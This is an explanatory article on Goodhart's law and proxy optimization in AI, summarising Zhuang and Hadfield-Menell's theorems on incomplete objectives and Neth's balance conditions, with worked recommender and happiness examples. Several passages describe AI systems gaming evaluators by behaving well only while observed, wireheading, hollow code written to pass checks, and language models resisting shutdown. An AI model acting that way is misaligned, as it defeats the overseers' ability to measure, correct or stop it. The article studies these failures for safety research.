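The regulator picks the first state, which is better for the agent and worse for the regulator. The agent's shortlist looks neutral because the agent's utility averages zero across the two states. The shortlist works in the agent's favor because the agent knows how the regulator will choose.

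An agent that knows how it is evaluated can avoid correction without doing what the evaluator wants. If the house program learns that a neighbor checks the temperature on Sundays, it can heat the house only on Sundays. Demski and Garrabrant point out that adversaries have reason to wait until testing is over to manipulate anything, so adversarial failure is even harder to observe in advance than extremal failure. They also warn that adversaries can arise from within, because a search over a large enough space of programs or plans will include some with adversarial strategies. In 2022, Gao and colleagues judged the language models in their experiments too weak for such strategies but thought it "entirely plausible" that later systems would be capable of them.

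### One case under several labels

The four kinds often occur together, as Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge, and a single case can fit more than one definition. Demski and Garrabrant discuss *wireheading*, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. They suggest it could count as extremal, because the highest scores occur in an unusual cluster of states where the agent has tampered with the signal. It could also count as causal, because tampering breaks the link between the signal and what it measured. They leave open whether it is a fifth kind.

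A nearly aligned agent is hard to classify for a similar reason. Its failure at the boiler is extremal if we treat the agent as the designers' tool, and adversarial if we treat it as a separate party with a different goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's "non-causal cobra effect" covers both descriptions. The regulator gives an agent an incentive tied to the proxy, and the agent then optimizes so hard that regressional or extremal failure follows. The name comes from a possibly apocryphal bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use, and that regressional failure seems unlike anything the original law was about.

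A failure's label can also change when people define the categories by results. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies the taxonomy to coding agents and calls a failure extremal if, past some threshold, more optimization makes the true outcome worse. It classifies 2,243 recorded runs with hollow implementations as extremal because they satisfy the automatic check "to the point of pathology". Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, code written only to pass a check could equally be a causal failure, since the agent has improved its score without getting closer to the goal.

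A definition of extremal failure based on its results also includes some cases that are strictly regressional. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* studies a proxy equal to true utility plus an independent error. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large true values, true utility can rise at first and then fall back to its starting average as optimization increases. This curve looks like extremal failure, but the relationship between proxy and goal is the same at extreme values as elsewhere, and the optimizer has only found larger errors. The researchers call their result regressional, and a technical follow-up is titled *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*.

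They also explain that the distinction matters because extreme optimization can push expected true utility below its starting point only if the error depends on true utility, as it does in the frozen house. A reviewer of the post thinks this dependence is usual. Smiles on human-looking faces are ordinarily a good sign that people are happy, but not in a world with far more lifelike dummies than people. Gao and colleagues likewise attribute the eventual fall in true utility in their reward-model experiments mainly to extremal failure, because noise that fits their formula could not have caused it.

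The taxonomy names mechanisms but doesn't predict when they will occur or how much damage they will do. Manheim and Garrabrant say the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy, but their models don't show how fast the effects grow with that power. To predict the failure in the house, we would need to know that the boundary lies at a saving of €800, that crossing it costs €9,000, and that the manual raises the largest saving the program can reach from €520 to €920. Other work gives conditions for particular cases. For example, *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes results that relate the harm to how often the proxy makes very large errors.

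Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the four kinds appear at successively higher levels of optimization power, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. This is the closest thing to a general forecast, but they offer only a rough ordering and report no measurements. Knowledge could easily change the order, since an agent that does very little searching can go straight to extremal failure after reading one page of a boiler manual.

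## A recommender system told to pursue two of four goods

The program let the pipes in the empty house freeze because the energy bill took no account of them. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a general reason to expect such outcomes. When a system optimizes an objective that depends on only some of the variables it can affect, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and people may care about one of those variables. In a longer extract in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*, Russell's main concern is "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", where quality means expected utility under the utility function the designers supplied.

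When an agent lowers a variable that its objective ignores, it is usually because the variable competes with something in the objective for money, time or space. Economists had already studied this kind of competition between an employee's tasks when the employer can measure only some of them.

### Paying for part of a job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute about whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity and clear writing and drill the tested skills instead. Similarly, a factory worker paid by the piece may make more pieces of worse quality, or neglect the machine.

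In most of their analysis, the worker's cost of effort depends only on total effort across all tasks, so raising the pay for one task draws some effort away from the others. The case for rewarding a task therefore gets weaker as the competing tasks get harder to measure. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage, even if the employer can measure part of the work well and the worker would respond strongly to a bonus. *Popular information* (2016), the Nobel Prize's explanation of the work for which Holmström shared that year's economics prize, gives the example of a manager whose bonus depends on short-term cash flow and who neglects the company's long-term health.

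Employers have other options too. They can put the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks in another. They can also forbid activities that compete with work they can't measure. Designers could borrow both ideas for an AI system, but the fixed wage is harder to transfer. Most teachers would teach reasonably well without a bonus, whereas an agent that chose purely by its score would have no grounds for choosing anything if every outcome scored the same. (This comparison is an inference.)

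### The model and the example

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when an agent pursues an incomplete objective as far as it can. In its model, a human has preferences about the world, but only a robot acts on it. The state of the world is a list of L numbers called *attributes*, and the human wants more of each.

- True utility, U, rises whenever any attribute rises.
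- A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, determines which states s are feasible. The cost C also rises with every attribute, so once the state is at the limit, the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.
- Each attribute has a floor, b, below which it can't fall.
- The proxy depends on only J of the L attributes and rises with each of them. The rest are the omitted attributes.
- The robot changes the state gradually and never leaves the feasible set. Over time, its proxy score approaches the highest feasible score.

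The last assumption represents strong optimization in the model. Otherwise, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the robot as a black box. The human chooses which attributes go into the proxy but can't include them all, because listing everything people care about would take too much thought and engineering.

The example is a recommender system, which ranks the posts or videos that a user sees. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality (whether people have meaningful interactions), content diversity, and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. Because user attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100.

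We can think of the square of each attribute's value as the effort needed to reach it. Raising an attribute from 1 to 2 takes 3 units of effort, while raising it from 7 to 8 takes 15. The four attributes share a budget of 100 units.

Revenue is easy to measure but community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers settle for a proxy that combines revenue and engagement quality. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start the system with a chronological or random ranking, which is high in diversity and well-being. As the system optimizes, true utility rises, levels off and then falls.

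The table below illustrates this curve with invented numbers. The values for each state are revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being, in that order. The system raises the two proxy attributes together by lowering the other two together.

| State | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4) | 6 | 18.8 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (6, 6, 3.7, 3.7) | 12 | 19.5 |
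| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

A designer who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement. True utility peaks at 20, the most the budget allows, and every step past that peak is overoptimization. The last step is especially harmful because it adds 0.14 to the proxy score but lowers true utility by 1.86.

The floor in this example has to be zero because the model requires the cost to rise with every attribute, and squares rise only from zero upward. Diversity of −3 would use as much of the budget as diversity of 3, so the system would have no reason to push it below zero.

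### Why the omitted goods end at the floor

Diversity and well-being both end at zero, and this doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Theorem 1 in the paper applies to any proxy that is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it includes. If the state converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum.

To prove this, suppose the final state left diversity above its floor. Lowering diversity slightly would reduce the cost, because the cost rises with every attribute. The robot could then raise revenue slightly and still satisfy the constraint. The proxy includes revenue but not diversity, so the new state would score higher. The final state therefore didn't have the highest feasible score, and a robot whose score approaches the highest could not have settled there.

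At (7, 7, 1, 1), for instance, cutting diversity from 1 to 0 frees one unit of effort, which is enough to raise revenue from 7 to √50, or about 7.07.

The theorem turns Russell's "often" into "always", but only for a proxy that rewards every further increase and a robot that pursues it to the limit. The forum post *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* considers a target that isn't extreme. In its example, an AI system that wants as many widgets as possible gains from taking over the world, because it could then make 10⁶⁰ of them. A system whose target is exactly 15 seems to have no reason to do anything unusual. But suppose that chance events disturb production and that the system's score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets. Its expected score is then

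−(variance of v) − (average of v − 15)²

Once the average is right, the system can still improve its score by making the variance unusually small, perhaps by building excess capacity or taking control of its suppliers. These gains shrink quickly. Cutting the standard deviation from 2 to 1 adds 3 points, while cutting it from 0.2 to 0.1 adds only 0.03. An ordinary target is therefore a safeguard against an agent that stops when the gains get small, but not against one that pursues every fraction of a point.

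Theorem 1 doesn't show that the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that it "may not even be suboptimal". For example, if the recommender's proxy counted three of the four attributes, the system would end at about (5.8, 5.8, 5.8, 0). That state is worth 17.3, which is less than the peak of 20 but more than the starting value of 16.

### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which an omission is ruinous. Pick any level of true utility, u, however low. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the problem *u-costly* if true utility is certain to end at or below u as the proxy score approaches its maximum. (If the score only keeps returning close to its maximum, true utility must keep dropping to u or below.) The theorem shows that two statements are equivalent:

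- For every u, the set of feasible states with true utility of at least u is compact.
- For every u, every continuous, strictly increasing proxy that leaves something out, and every omitted attribute, the problem is u-costly if that attribute's floor is low enough.

A set of states is *compact* if it includes its own boundary and no attribute can grow or fall without limit inside it. This means that if you change the world far enough in any direction, the result is impossible or bad.

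Consider an invented example with only two attributes, x and y, a budget of x + y ≤ 10, and a proxy that counts only x. If true utility is x + y, then (10, 0), (100, −90) and (1,000, −990) are all feasible and all worth 10. The feasible states worth at least 5 form an endless strip, which isn't compact. Optimizing x does no harm here, because the human values each unit of x gained as much as the unit of y given up for it.

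Now suppose that

U = 2 − e^(−x) − e^(−y)

so that an attribute matters little when there is plenty of it and a great deal when it is very low. The sets are now compact. The balanced state (5, 5) is worth nearly 2. If the floor of y is 0, the robot ends at (10, 0), which is worth 1. If the floor is −2, it ends at (12, −2), which is worth −5.4, and if the floor is −5, it ends at (15, −5), which is worth about −146. Lowering the floor further makes the loss as large as we like.

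The proof that compactness leads to ruin extends the argument for Theorem 1. For any utility level u, the set of feasible states worth at least u is compact, so one of them has the highest proxy score. Lowering an omitted attribute slightly from that state makes room to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. If the floor is low enough to allow this, the new state is feasible and scores higher than any state worth u or more. The robot's score approaches the highest feasible score, so it eventually passes the best score in the set. From then on, true utility must be below u.

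For the converse, suppose that for some u the set isn't compact. Then there is an infinite sequence of feasible states, all worth at least u, along which some attribute grows or falls without limit. If the attribute grows, a proxy that counts only that attribute avoids ruin, because the robot can follow the sequence and raise its score forever while true utility keeps returning to at least u. If the attribute falls, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a proxy from the other attributes whose score rises along the sequence. So some incomplete proxy avoids ruin, though it may not be one any designer would choose.

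Theorem 2 holds for any optimization method, but it concerns only the limit, so we can't use it to predict how soon true utility will start to fall. Critics dispute how often real preferences satisfy the compactness condition. The floor matters just as much, because the recommender's floor of zero keeps true utility from ending below 10, even if the proxy includes only one attribute and the system spends its whole budget on it. The two theorems also don't cover proxies that include every attribute but weight some of them wrongly.

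### Why the early gains are real

True utility rises at first because the system starts with too little revenue and engagement for its designers' own taste. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell express this with the *sensitivity* of an attribute:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

An attribute's sensitivity is the true utility that a small increase in it adds per unit of cost. In the recommender, a small increase in any attribute adds the same amount to true utility, but the cost of that increase is proportional to twice the attribute's current level. The sensitivity at level s is therefore 1/(2s).

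At the start, sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so shifting a small amount of effort from diversity to revenue raises true utility by about 0.43 per unit. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 0.1 and no shift helps. At (7, 7, 1, 1), the original sensitivities are swapped, and the same shift lowers true utility by about 0.43 per unit. The proxy doesn't reflect this change because it omits diversity and well-being.

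Sensitivity can fall as an attribute grows, either because people care less about getting more of something they already have plenty of (diminishing marginal utility) or because each further unit requires giving up more of other things (increasing opportunity cost). The fall comes entirely from increasing opportunity cost in the recommender, and entirely from diminishing marginal utility in the two-attribute example with exponentials.

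Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that sensitivity that never increases as an attribute grows, and tends to zero, is enough for compactness and so for the ruin in Theorem 2. The proof requires true utility and cost to each be a sum of separate terms, one per attribute. It also requires the cost of each attribute to always rise at some minimum rate or faster. Diminishing returns are a standard assumption in economics, so the theorem covers many textbook cases. They also make an incomplete proxy hard to reject in a short trial, because the early results may be good for everyone.

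### Giving the omitted goods some weight

The robot in this model gives the omitted attributes no weight. Training might instead lead an agent to give some weight to what its evaluators can't measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, study this case by applying Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to AI agents. Their agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, each with diminishing returns. A number λ between 0 and 1 represents how far the evaluation, rather than the principal's own objective, drives the agent's behavior. The agent gives each unmeasured dimension 1 − λ times the weight the principal gives it.

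Wang and Huang conclude that the unmeasured dimensions get at most as much effort as the principal would want, and typically less. Effort on an unmeasured dimension drops to zero only if even the first unit spent on it would yield less, by the agent's weights, than the same unit spent elsewhere.

The recommender fits their model if each attribute is the square root of the effort spent on it. Suppose the evaluation gives revenue and engagement quality the weights that the designers would. (The calculation is an illustration.) The agent's best choice then makes each attribute proportional to its weight:

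- At λ = 0.5, it ends at (6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2), which is worth 19.0.
- At λ = 0.9, it ends at (7.0, 7.0, 0.7, 0.7), which is worth 15.5.
- As λ approaches 1, true utility approaches the 14.1 of the original example.

An agent that gives the omitted goods half their proper weight thus loses only about one point out of 20. A modest weight on the harm also prevented most of the damage in the lever problem.

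### Moving along the frontier and enlarging it

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't give their robot a world model. It simply gets closer to the top score the longer it optimizes. To see what knowledge would do, we can let the recommender's reachable set start small and grow as it learns. (The numbers in this part are again invented.)

Suppose the system always uses the highest-scoring ranking it knows, which at first is the chronological one, at (1, 1, 7, 7). Then it learns which topics hold people's attention, which notifications bring them back, and which posts start conversations. Each discovery lets it trade a little more diversity and well-being for revenue and engagement, which moves it one row down the first table. Such knowledge moves the system *along the frontier*, the set of states that use up the whole budget. The first discoveries raise true utility from 16 to 20, and the later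 ones lower it to 14.1. An equally clever discovery can therefore help or harm the designers, depending on how far along the frontier the system already is.

Other discoveries let the system achieve more with the same attention and screen space. For example, it might learn to predict which posts a user would skip, freeing those slots for something better. Suppose such discoveries raise the limit on the sum of squares from 100 to 225, so that the frontier, which is part of a sphere, grows in radius from 10 to 15. The system still drives diversity and well-being to zero, but it now ends at (10.6, 10.6, 0, 0). True utility is 21.2, which is higher than the best outcome possible before the discoveries.

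For a frontier of radius R, the final state is worth √2 × R and the best state is worth 2R, so the system always delivers about 71% of the true utility it could have delivered. When the radius grows from 10 to 15, the shortfall grows from 5.9 to 8.8, even though the outcome improves. Whether the designers should be pleased depends on whether they compare the outcome with what they had before or with the best state.

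Once the omitted goods are at their floors, a larger frontier can't hurt the designers of this recommender, because the system can't reduce diversity or well-being any further. But knowledge can also lower the floors. In the house example, the program couldn't set the temperature below the thermostat's minimum of seven degrees until it learned about the service menu. In the two-attribute example, learning how to push y down to −2 instead of 0 would lower true utility from 1 to −5.4 with the same budget.

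The improvement to 21.2 also depends on true utility being a plain sum, which lets extra revenue make up for lost well-being point for point. If the goods can't replace one another, as when revenue is worthless to a platform whose community has collapsed, we can instead define true utility as four times the fourth root of the product of the attributes. The balanced state (5, 5, 5, 5) is still worth 20, but any state with an attribute at zero is worth nothing. For an intermediate case, we can add the square roots of the attributes, square the total and divide by four.

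| How far the goods can replace one another | (1, 1, 7, 7) | (5, 5, 5, 5) | Final state, radius 10 | Final state, radius 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully (sum) | 16 | 20 | 14.1 | 21.2 |
| Partly (square roots) | 13.3 | 20 | 7.1 | 10.6 |
| Not at all (product) | 10.6 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Now suppose a system at the balanced state makes both kinds of discovery at once, so the frontier grows to radius 15 and the system learns how to move all the way along it. If the goods can fully replace one another, true utility rises from 20 to 21.2. If they can only partly replace one another, it falls to 10.6, and the radius would have to reach about 28 to make up the loss. If they can't replace one another at all, it falls to zero, and no growth in the frontier would help. The same knowledge and proxy can therefore be mildly good or disastrous, depending on how willing the designers are to accept more of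 some goods in exchange for losing others.

New abilities may also add to what a proxy leaves out. Wang and Huang assume that each tool adds at least one dimension of quality and that, because tools interact, a fixed share of the pairs of tools add one more each. If every pair adds one, four tools bring at least 10 dimensions and twenty tools bring at least 210. As tools are added, the share of quality that evaluators measure shrinks toward zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption about pairs, which Wang and Huang support by comparing tools to the modules of a large software project. Even if the count is right, many of the unmeasured interactions might hardly matter.

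### Holding the omitted goods fixed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze two remedies. For both, they keep the compactness condition and assume that true utility is smooth and concave and that cost is smooth and convex. Roughly, each further gain adds no more utility than the last and incurs no less cost.

One remedy is to have the robot keep every omitted attribute at its starting value. The designers define the proxy as true utility with those starting values filled in. The proxy then equals true utility in every state the robot visits, so overoptimization can't occur.

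This can rule out some improvements. At (1, 1, 7, 7), diversity and well-being use 98 of the 100 units of effort, and the system already makes the best use of the other 2. The total would stay at 16, although 20 is feasible. But if discoveries raise the budget to 225, the system can spend 127 units on revenue and engagement and reach about (8, 8, 7, 7), which is worth 29.9 out of a possible 30. With the omitted goods fixed, learning how to trade them away makes no difference, and the designers get nearly all the benefit of a larger frontier.

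The robot must avoid changing a large set of attributes that nobody has listed, which is difficult. Researchers have tried limiting how much an agent changes the world overall, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect a robust version of this limit to remain hard to build.

### Updating the proxy in time

The other remedy is regular supervision. The human observes the state at fixed intervals δ and each time keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because a robot could destroy an enormous amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the first check. Only switching the robot off immediately would guarantee avoiding a loss.

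Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is *efficient*, meaning it makes no unnecessary changes. It never moves to a state if another feasible state scores at least as well on the proxy while changing no attribute more and at least one attribute less. An efficient recommender may still sacrifice diversity, but only to gain revenue or engagement.

For such a robot, Theorem 3 shows how to choose a proxy that is safe for a while. The human picks the J attributes with the highest sensitivities in the current state and fills in the current values of all the others. The chosen attributes must be strictly more sensitive than the rest. Then, within some neighborhood of the current state, every efficient move that raises the proxy score also raises true utility. Such moves shift effort from attributes that give less true utility per unit of cost to attributes that give more. Near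 the starting state, the sensitivities don't change enough to cancel the gain.

The human has to update the proxy before the robot leaves this neighborhood. If the robot's speed is below ε, it can travel at most ε × δ in the time δ between checks, so the guarantee holds if the neighborhood extends at least that far in every direction. The designers can satisfy this condition by slowing the robot or checking more often.

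The recommender travels a distance of about 6.4 along the frontier from its starting state to the peak, and 14.3 to the final state. At a speed of one unit a week, designers who checked weekly could stop it within one unit of passing the peak, when true utility would still be at least 19.9. At twenty units a week, it would reach the final state in five days, before the first check. If better knowledge lets a system change its surroundings faster, a schedule of checks that was safe for an earlier version may be too slow, even though the proxy is the same. (This is an inference.)

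Checking often isn't enough if the designers can't tell which attributes currently matter most. They would have to rank all four sensitivities, including that of community well-being, which they left out of the proxy because it was hard to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the robot must not hinder attempts to change its proxy.

This method can also stall before it reaches the best state. Suppose the proxy can include two attributes and the system is at (4, 4, 4, 7.2), which is worth 19.2. The first three attributes are equally sensitive, so no two are strictly more sensitive than the rest. Theorem 3 therefore offers no guarantee, even though shifting effort away from well-being would improve the state.

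Combining the two remedies solves this problem. At each check, the human names only the most and the least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the robot holds everything else fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the state then converges to one the human likes best, but their proof requires the robot to meet the demanding conditions of both remedies. From (4, 4, 4, 7.2), the recommender would first trade well-being for revenue until both were about 5.8, which raises true utility to 19.7. Two more exchanges would bring it to (5, 5, 5, 5).

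## When leaving out a value does and does not cause harm

An omitted attribute can fall to its minimum without making the overall outcome worse. In the recommender example, the outcome was better than the starting point when the proxy counted three of the four goods, even though the fourth fell to zero. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) asks when maximizing a proxy does harm. He calls the harmful outcome *proxy failure*, a term he takes from *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024), which describes the same pattern in government, evolution and AI.

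### Happiness without beauty

In Neth's main example, the world has two attributes, happiness and beauty, and true utility is their sum. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources restrict them to states where

2^happiness + 2^beauty ≤ 20

Each further unit of happiness or beauty takes twice as many resources as the one before. The best state has about 3.32 units of each and is worth 6.64. Suppose beauty is too hard to measure, so the proxy counts only happiness. An agent that maximizes this proxy ends up with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, which is worth 4.25.

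Whether that is a loss depends on where the agent began. From (3, 3), true utility falls from 6 to 4.25. From (2, 2), it rises from 4 to 4.25, so people end up slightly better off even with no beauty.

Even from (3, 3), the agent can do some good at first, because that state uses only 16 of the 20 units of resources. It can raise happiness to 3.58 without reducing beauty, which brings true utility to 6.58. After that, it can raise happiness further only by reducing beauty. Cutting beauty from 3 to 2 adds 0.42 to happiness, cutting it from 2 to 1 adds 0.17, and cutting it from 1 to 0 adds only 0.08.

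### Two objections to compactness

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that leaving out a value is disastrous when the feasible states above any given level of true utility form a compact set. Neth argues that this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

It is too weak because the happiness example satisfies it, yet an agent that starts at (2, 2) does no harm. The theorem guarantees a loss only if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough, and here the floor of zero stops the agent in time. A floor just below −0.26 would have turned the small gain into a loss. With a floor of −10, the agent would gain another 0.07 of happiness at the price of 10 units of beauty, and true utility would end at −5.7. (The figures for lower floors are an illustration.)

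Neth objects that real floors may not be low, in which case compactness doesn't explain why anything would go wrong. This doesn't show an error in the theorem, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list a low floor as one of their two key criteria.

The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. Suppose no state could be worth less than −100. Then all the states within the budget are worth at least −100. Compactness ignores the floors, and without them these states extend downward forever, so they don't form a compact set. But a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth's example replaces the sum with an S-shaped function,

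1 / (1 + e^−(happiness + beauty))

which ranks all states exactly as the sum does but stays between 0 and 1. The agent still ends at (4.25, 0), and this is still worse than (3, 3), but compactness fails.

The second objection doesn't count against the theorem as an answer to its own question. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell asked when losses have no limit, and a utility function with a lower limit rules such losses out. Compactness is a poor answer only to the more ordinary question of whether a proxy does any harm. (This assessment is an inference.)

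### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two other conditions. One of them, *Minimal Balance*, holds if at least one omitted attribute is above its floor in every feasible state with the highest true utility. An agent that fully maximizes its proxy drives all the omitted attributes to their floors, so it can't reach any of those states if Minimal Balance holds. Neth compares the attributes to parties bargaining over fixed resources, where a good settlement would be unlikely to leave all the omitted parties with nothing.

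A world that falls short of the best may still improve on the start, as it did for the agent that started at (2, 2), so *Actual Balance* is stricter. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor at the start, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the start. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if the agent had done nothing. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximizes its number of publications. The department might benefit from publishing more papers that are each slightly less significant, but no number of papers would make up for losing all significance.

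In the happiness example, a state without beauty is worth at most 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) and fails at (2, 2). Neth also constructs cases where even Minimal Balance fails. In one, restated here in terms of happiness and beauty, happiness counts double and beauty takes eight times as much to produce as before. The best state then has no beauty and 3.58 of happiness, which is the state an agent that cares only about happiness will choose. In another, happiness again counts double, but the constraint is instead that the two attributes add up to at most 5.

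| Case (floors at zero) | Compactness | Minimal Balance | Actual Balance | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example, from (3, 3) | holds | holds | holds | worse than the start |
| Main example, from (2, 2) | holds | holds | fails | better than the start, short of the best |
| S-shaped utility, from (3, 3) | fails | holds | holds | worse than the start |
| Costly beauty | holds | fails | fails | the best |
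| Sum of at most 5 | fails | fails | fails | the best |

Actual Balance matches the harmful cases in this table, but harm can also occur without it. Suppose a proxy omits both heating and blankets. A house with no heating and plenty of blankets may be fine, and so may a warm house with no blankets, so neither attribute satisfies the condition by itself. The agent will cut both, however, and the family will freeze. A weaker condition would cover this case, namely that the start is better than every feasible state in which *all* the omitted attributes are at their floors. (This is an inference.)

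We learn little about the world from either version. Once we know that the agent will minimize an attribute, Actual Balance nearly amounts to assuming that the result will be bad. Neth defends it as plausible because the world is already somewhat well-rounded and there is usually some reason for the way things are. The condition is most useful for identifying what designers would have to check.

### How precisely we must measure value

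The three conditions also differ in how much they assume about measuring value. Compactness still holds if we multiply true utility by a positive number and add a constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. But it can fail under other changes that preserve the ranking of states, as the S-shaped function shows, so we need a scale on which differences in value can be compared to use it.

Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from worse to better, and the ranking can have gaps. Minimal Balance requires even less, since it depends only on which states are best. Someone who doubts that we can put numbers on happiness and beauty could accept both.

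But we do need the finer scale to say how much harm a proxy does. Neth defines two measures:

- *Ideal proxy loss* is the true utility of the best feasible state minus that of the state where the proxy is highest.
- *Actual proxy loss* is the true utility of the starting state minus that of the state where the proxy is highest.

In the main example, ideal proxy loss is 2.40, so it would be worth giving up 2 units to find and maximize true utility, but not 3. Actual proxy loss is 1.75 starting from (3, 3) and −0.25 starting from (2, 2), so the possible loss is seven times the possible gain. On the S-shaped scale, the loss is only about three times the gain, although the ranking of states is identical. Designers can therefore use a ranking to see that a proxy does harm from one starting point and good from another, but if they are unsure of their starting point, a ranking is not enough to decide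 whether to take the risk.

### What changes when the agent learns

Like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot, Neth's agent has no world model. To add knowledge, we can treat the lowest level of beauty that the agent knows how to bring about as its floor. An agent that has no idea how to turn the last two units of beauty into happiness will leave them alone. (The calculations in this part are an illustration.)

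| Lowest beauty within reach | Final state | True utility | Change from (3, 3) | Change from (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (3.58, 3) | 6.58 | +0.58 | – |
| 2 | (4, 2) | 6 | 0 | +2 |
| 1 | (4.17, 1) | 5.17 | −0.83 | +1.17 |
| 0 | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | −1.75 | +0.25 |
| −1 | (4.29, −1) | 3.29 | −2.71 | −0.71 |

Each discovery raises happiness and lowers true utility. If we apply the conditions to the reachable set, Minimal Balance holds in every row, so we can't use it to tell when the agent becomes dangerous, but we can use Actual Balance. From (3, 3), Actual Balance starts to hold once the agent can push beauty below 2, which is also when the agent starts to leave people worse off than they were. From (2, 2), it holds only in the last row, where the agent has found a way to make the world ugly instead of plain.

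A discovery can also make a harmless omission harmful. In the case of costly beauty, the agent originally reaches the best state, which is worth 7.17. If it then learns how to push beauty down to −5, it ends in a state worth 3.61. An owner who had carefully checked that beauty could be left out would have been right only until the agent learned this.

Knowledge that lets the agent do more with its resources can make up for such losses, as it can with the recommender. If discoveries raise the budget in the main example from 20 to more than 65, the agent can reach a happiness level above 6. Actual Balance then fails at (3, 3).

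Whether a proxy meets any of these conditions can therefore change over time. To check Actual Balance, designers would have to know the best state anyone could achieve by sacrificing beauty, including by methods the agent has yet to discover. Like the original theorem, Neth's results concern only the long run. Predicting how soon true utility will fall would require further assumptions about the agent's path.

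### Other proxies and uncertain outcomes

Neth calls a proxy that counts only some of the relevant attributes a *subset proxy*. Subset proxies are common because some attributes are hard to measure. A proxy that counts every attribute can also fail if it weighs them too simply, for instance by adding up goods that matter unequally. Cross and colleagues find that catastrophic proxies can exist even when the agent cares about all the attributes that humans do.

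A *correlated proxy* has no attributes in common with true utility. Someone might care about health and count steps because healthy people tend to walk more. In an appendix, Neth shows that the theorem about omitted attributes still applies, because its proof requires the proxy to rise with the attributes it counts but makes no such demand of true utility. Suppose health and steps compete for resources in the same way as beauty and happiness, and all the people observed so far were at (1, 1), (2, 2) or (3, 3). Steps predict health perfectly in this group. But an agent that maximizes steps ends with 4.25 of steps and no health, so the correlation disappears. (The figures are invented.)

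This explains how optimization can destroy a correlation, which was the mark of a Goodhart effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's definition. It depends on the two attributes being separately adjustable, though. If walking itself makes people healthier, an agent may be unable to maximize steps while driving health to its floor, and the model has no room for such a causal link. (This is an inference.)

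The main model also has no uncertainty. The appendix adds it by treating each state as a gamble and each attribute as its expected value. The theorems still hold, but true utility can then depend only on these averages. For example, if the attributes are happiness and beauty, a coin flip between (3, 3) and (1, 1) has the same averages as one between (3, 1) and (1, 3). People might well prefer one to the other because they care whether happiness and beauty occur together, but both have the same utility in the model.

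### Stopping when things get worse

Neth considers three ways to avoid proxy failure and thinks all of them face serious problems. One is not to write down a utility function at all. Decision theorists have proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain coherence rules acts as if they were maximizing some utility function, but the rules don't restrict which one. An AI system could follow all the rules and still kill everyone. Having it learn our preferences instead would be no easier than constructing a good proxy.

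Another option is to keep changing the proxy, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest. Their guarantee of reaching the best state requires designers to know how much every attribute currently matters and to hold constant the ones the proxy leaves out. Neth objects that people who could measure all this would hardly need a proxy. Machine-learning researchers sometimes use several proxies and check that the system does well on all of them, but they may all miss the same attribute.

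His most modest proposal is "chill optimization." Designers build the best proxy they can, let the agent maximize it, and stop as soon as true utility starts to fall. Then they look for a better proxy and repeat. They only need to notice whether things are getting better or worse, not measure true utility. In the happiness example, an agent that started at (3, 3) and stopped at the first sign of decline would reach about 6.58 out of a possible 6.64.

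The method doesn't guarantee any improvement, since things may get worse immediately. Harm may also take time to appear, or have another cause, such as a natural disaster. The method also requires the agent to let its owners switch it off. Neth notes some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still considers this problem more tractable than building an ideal proxy for every state.

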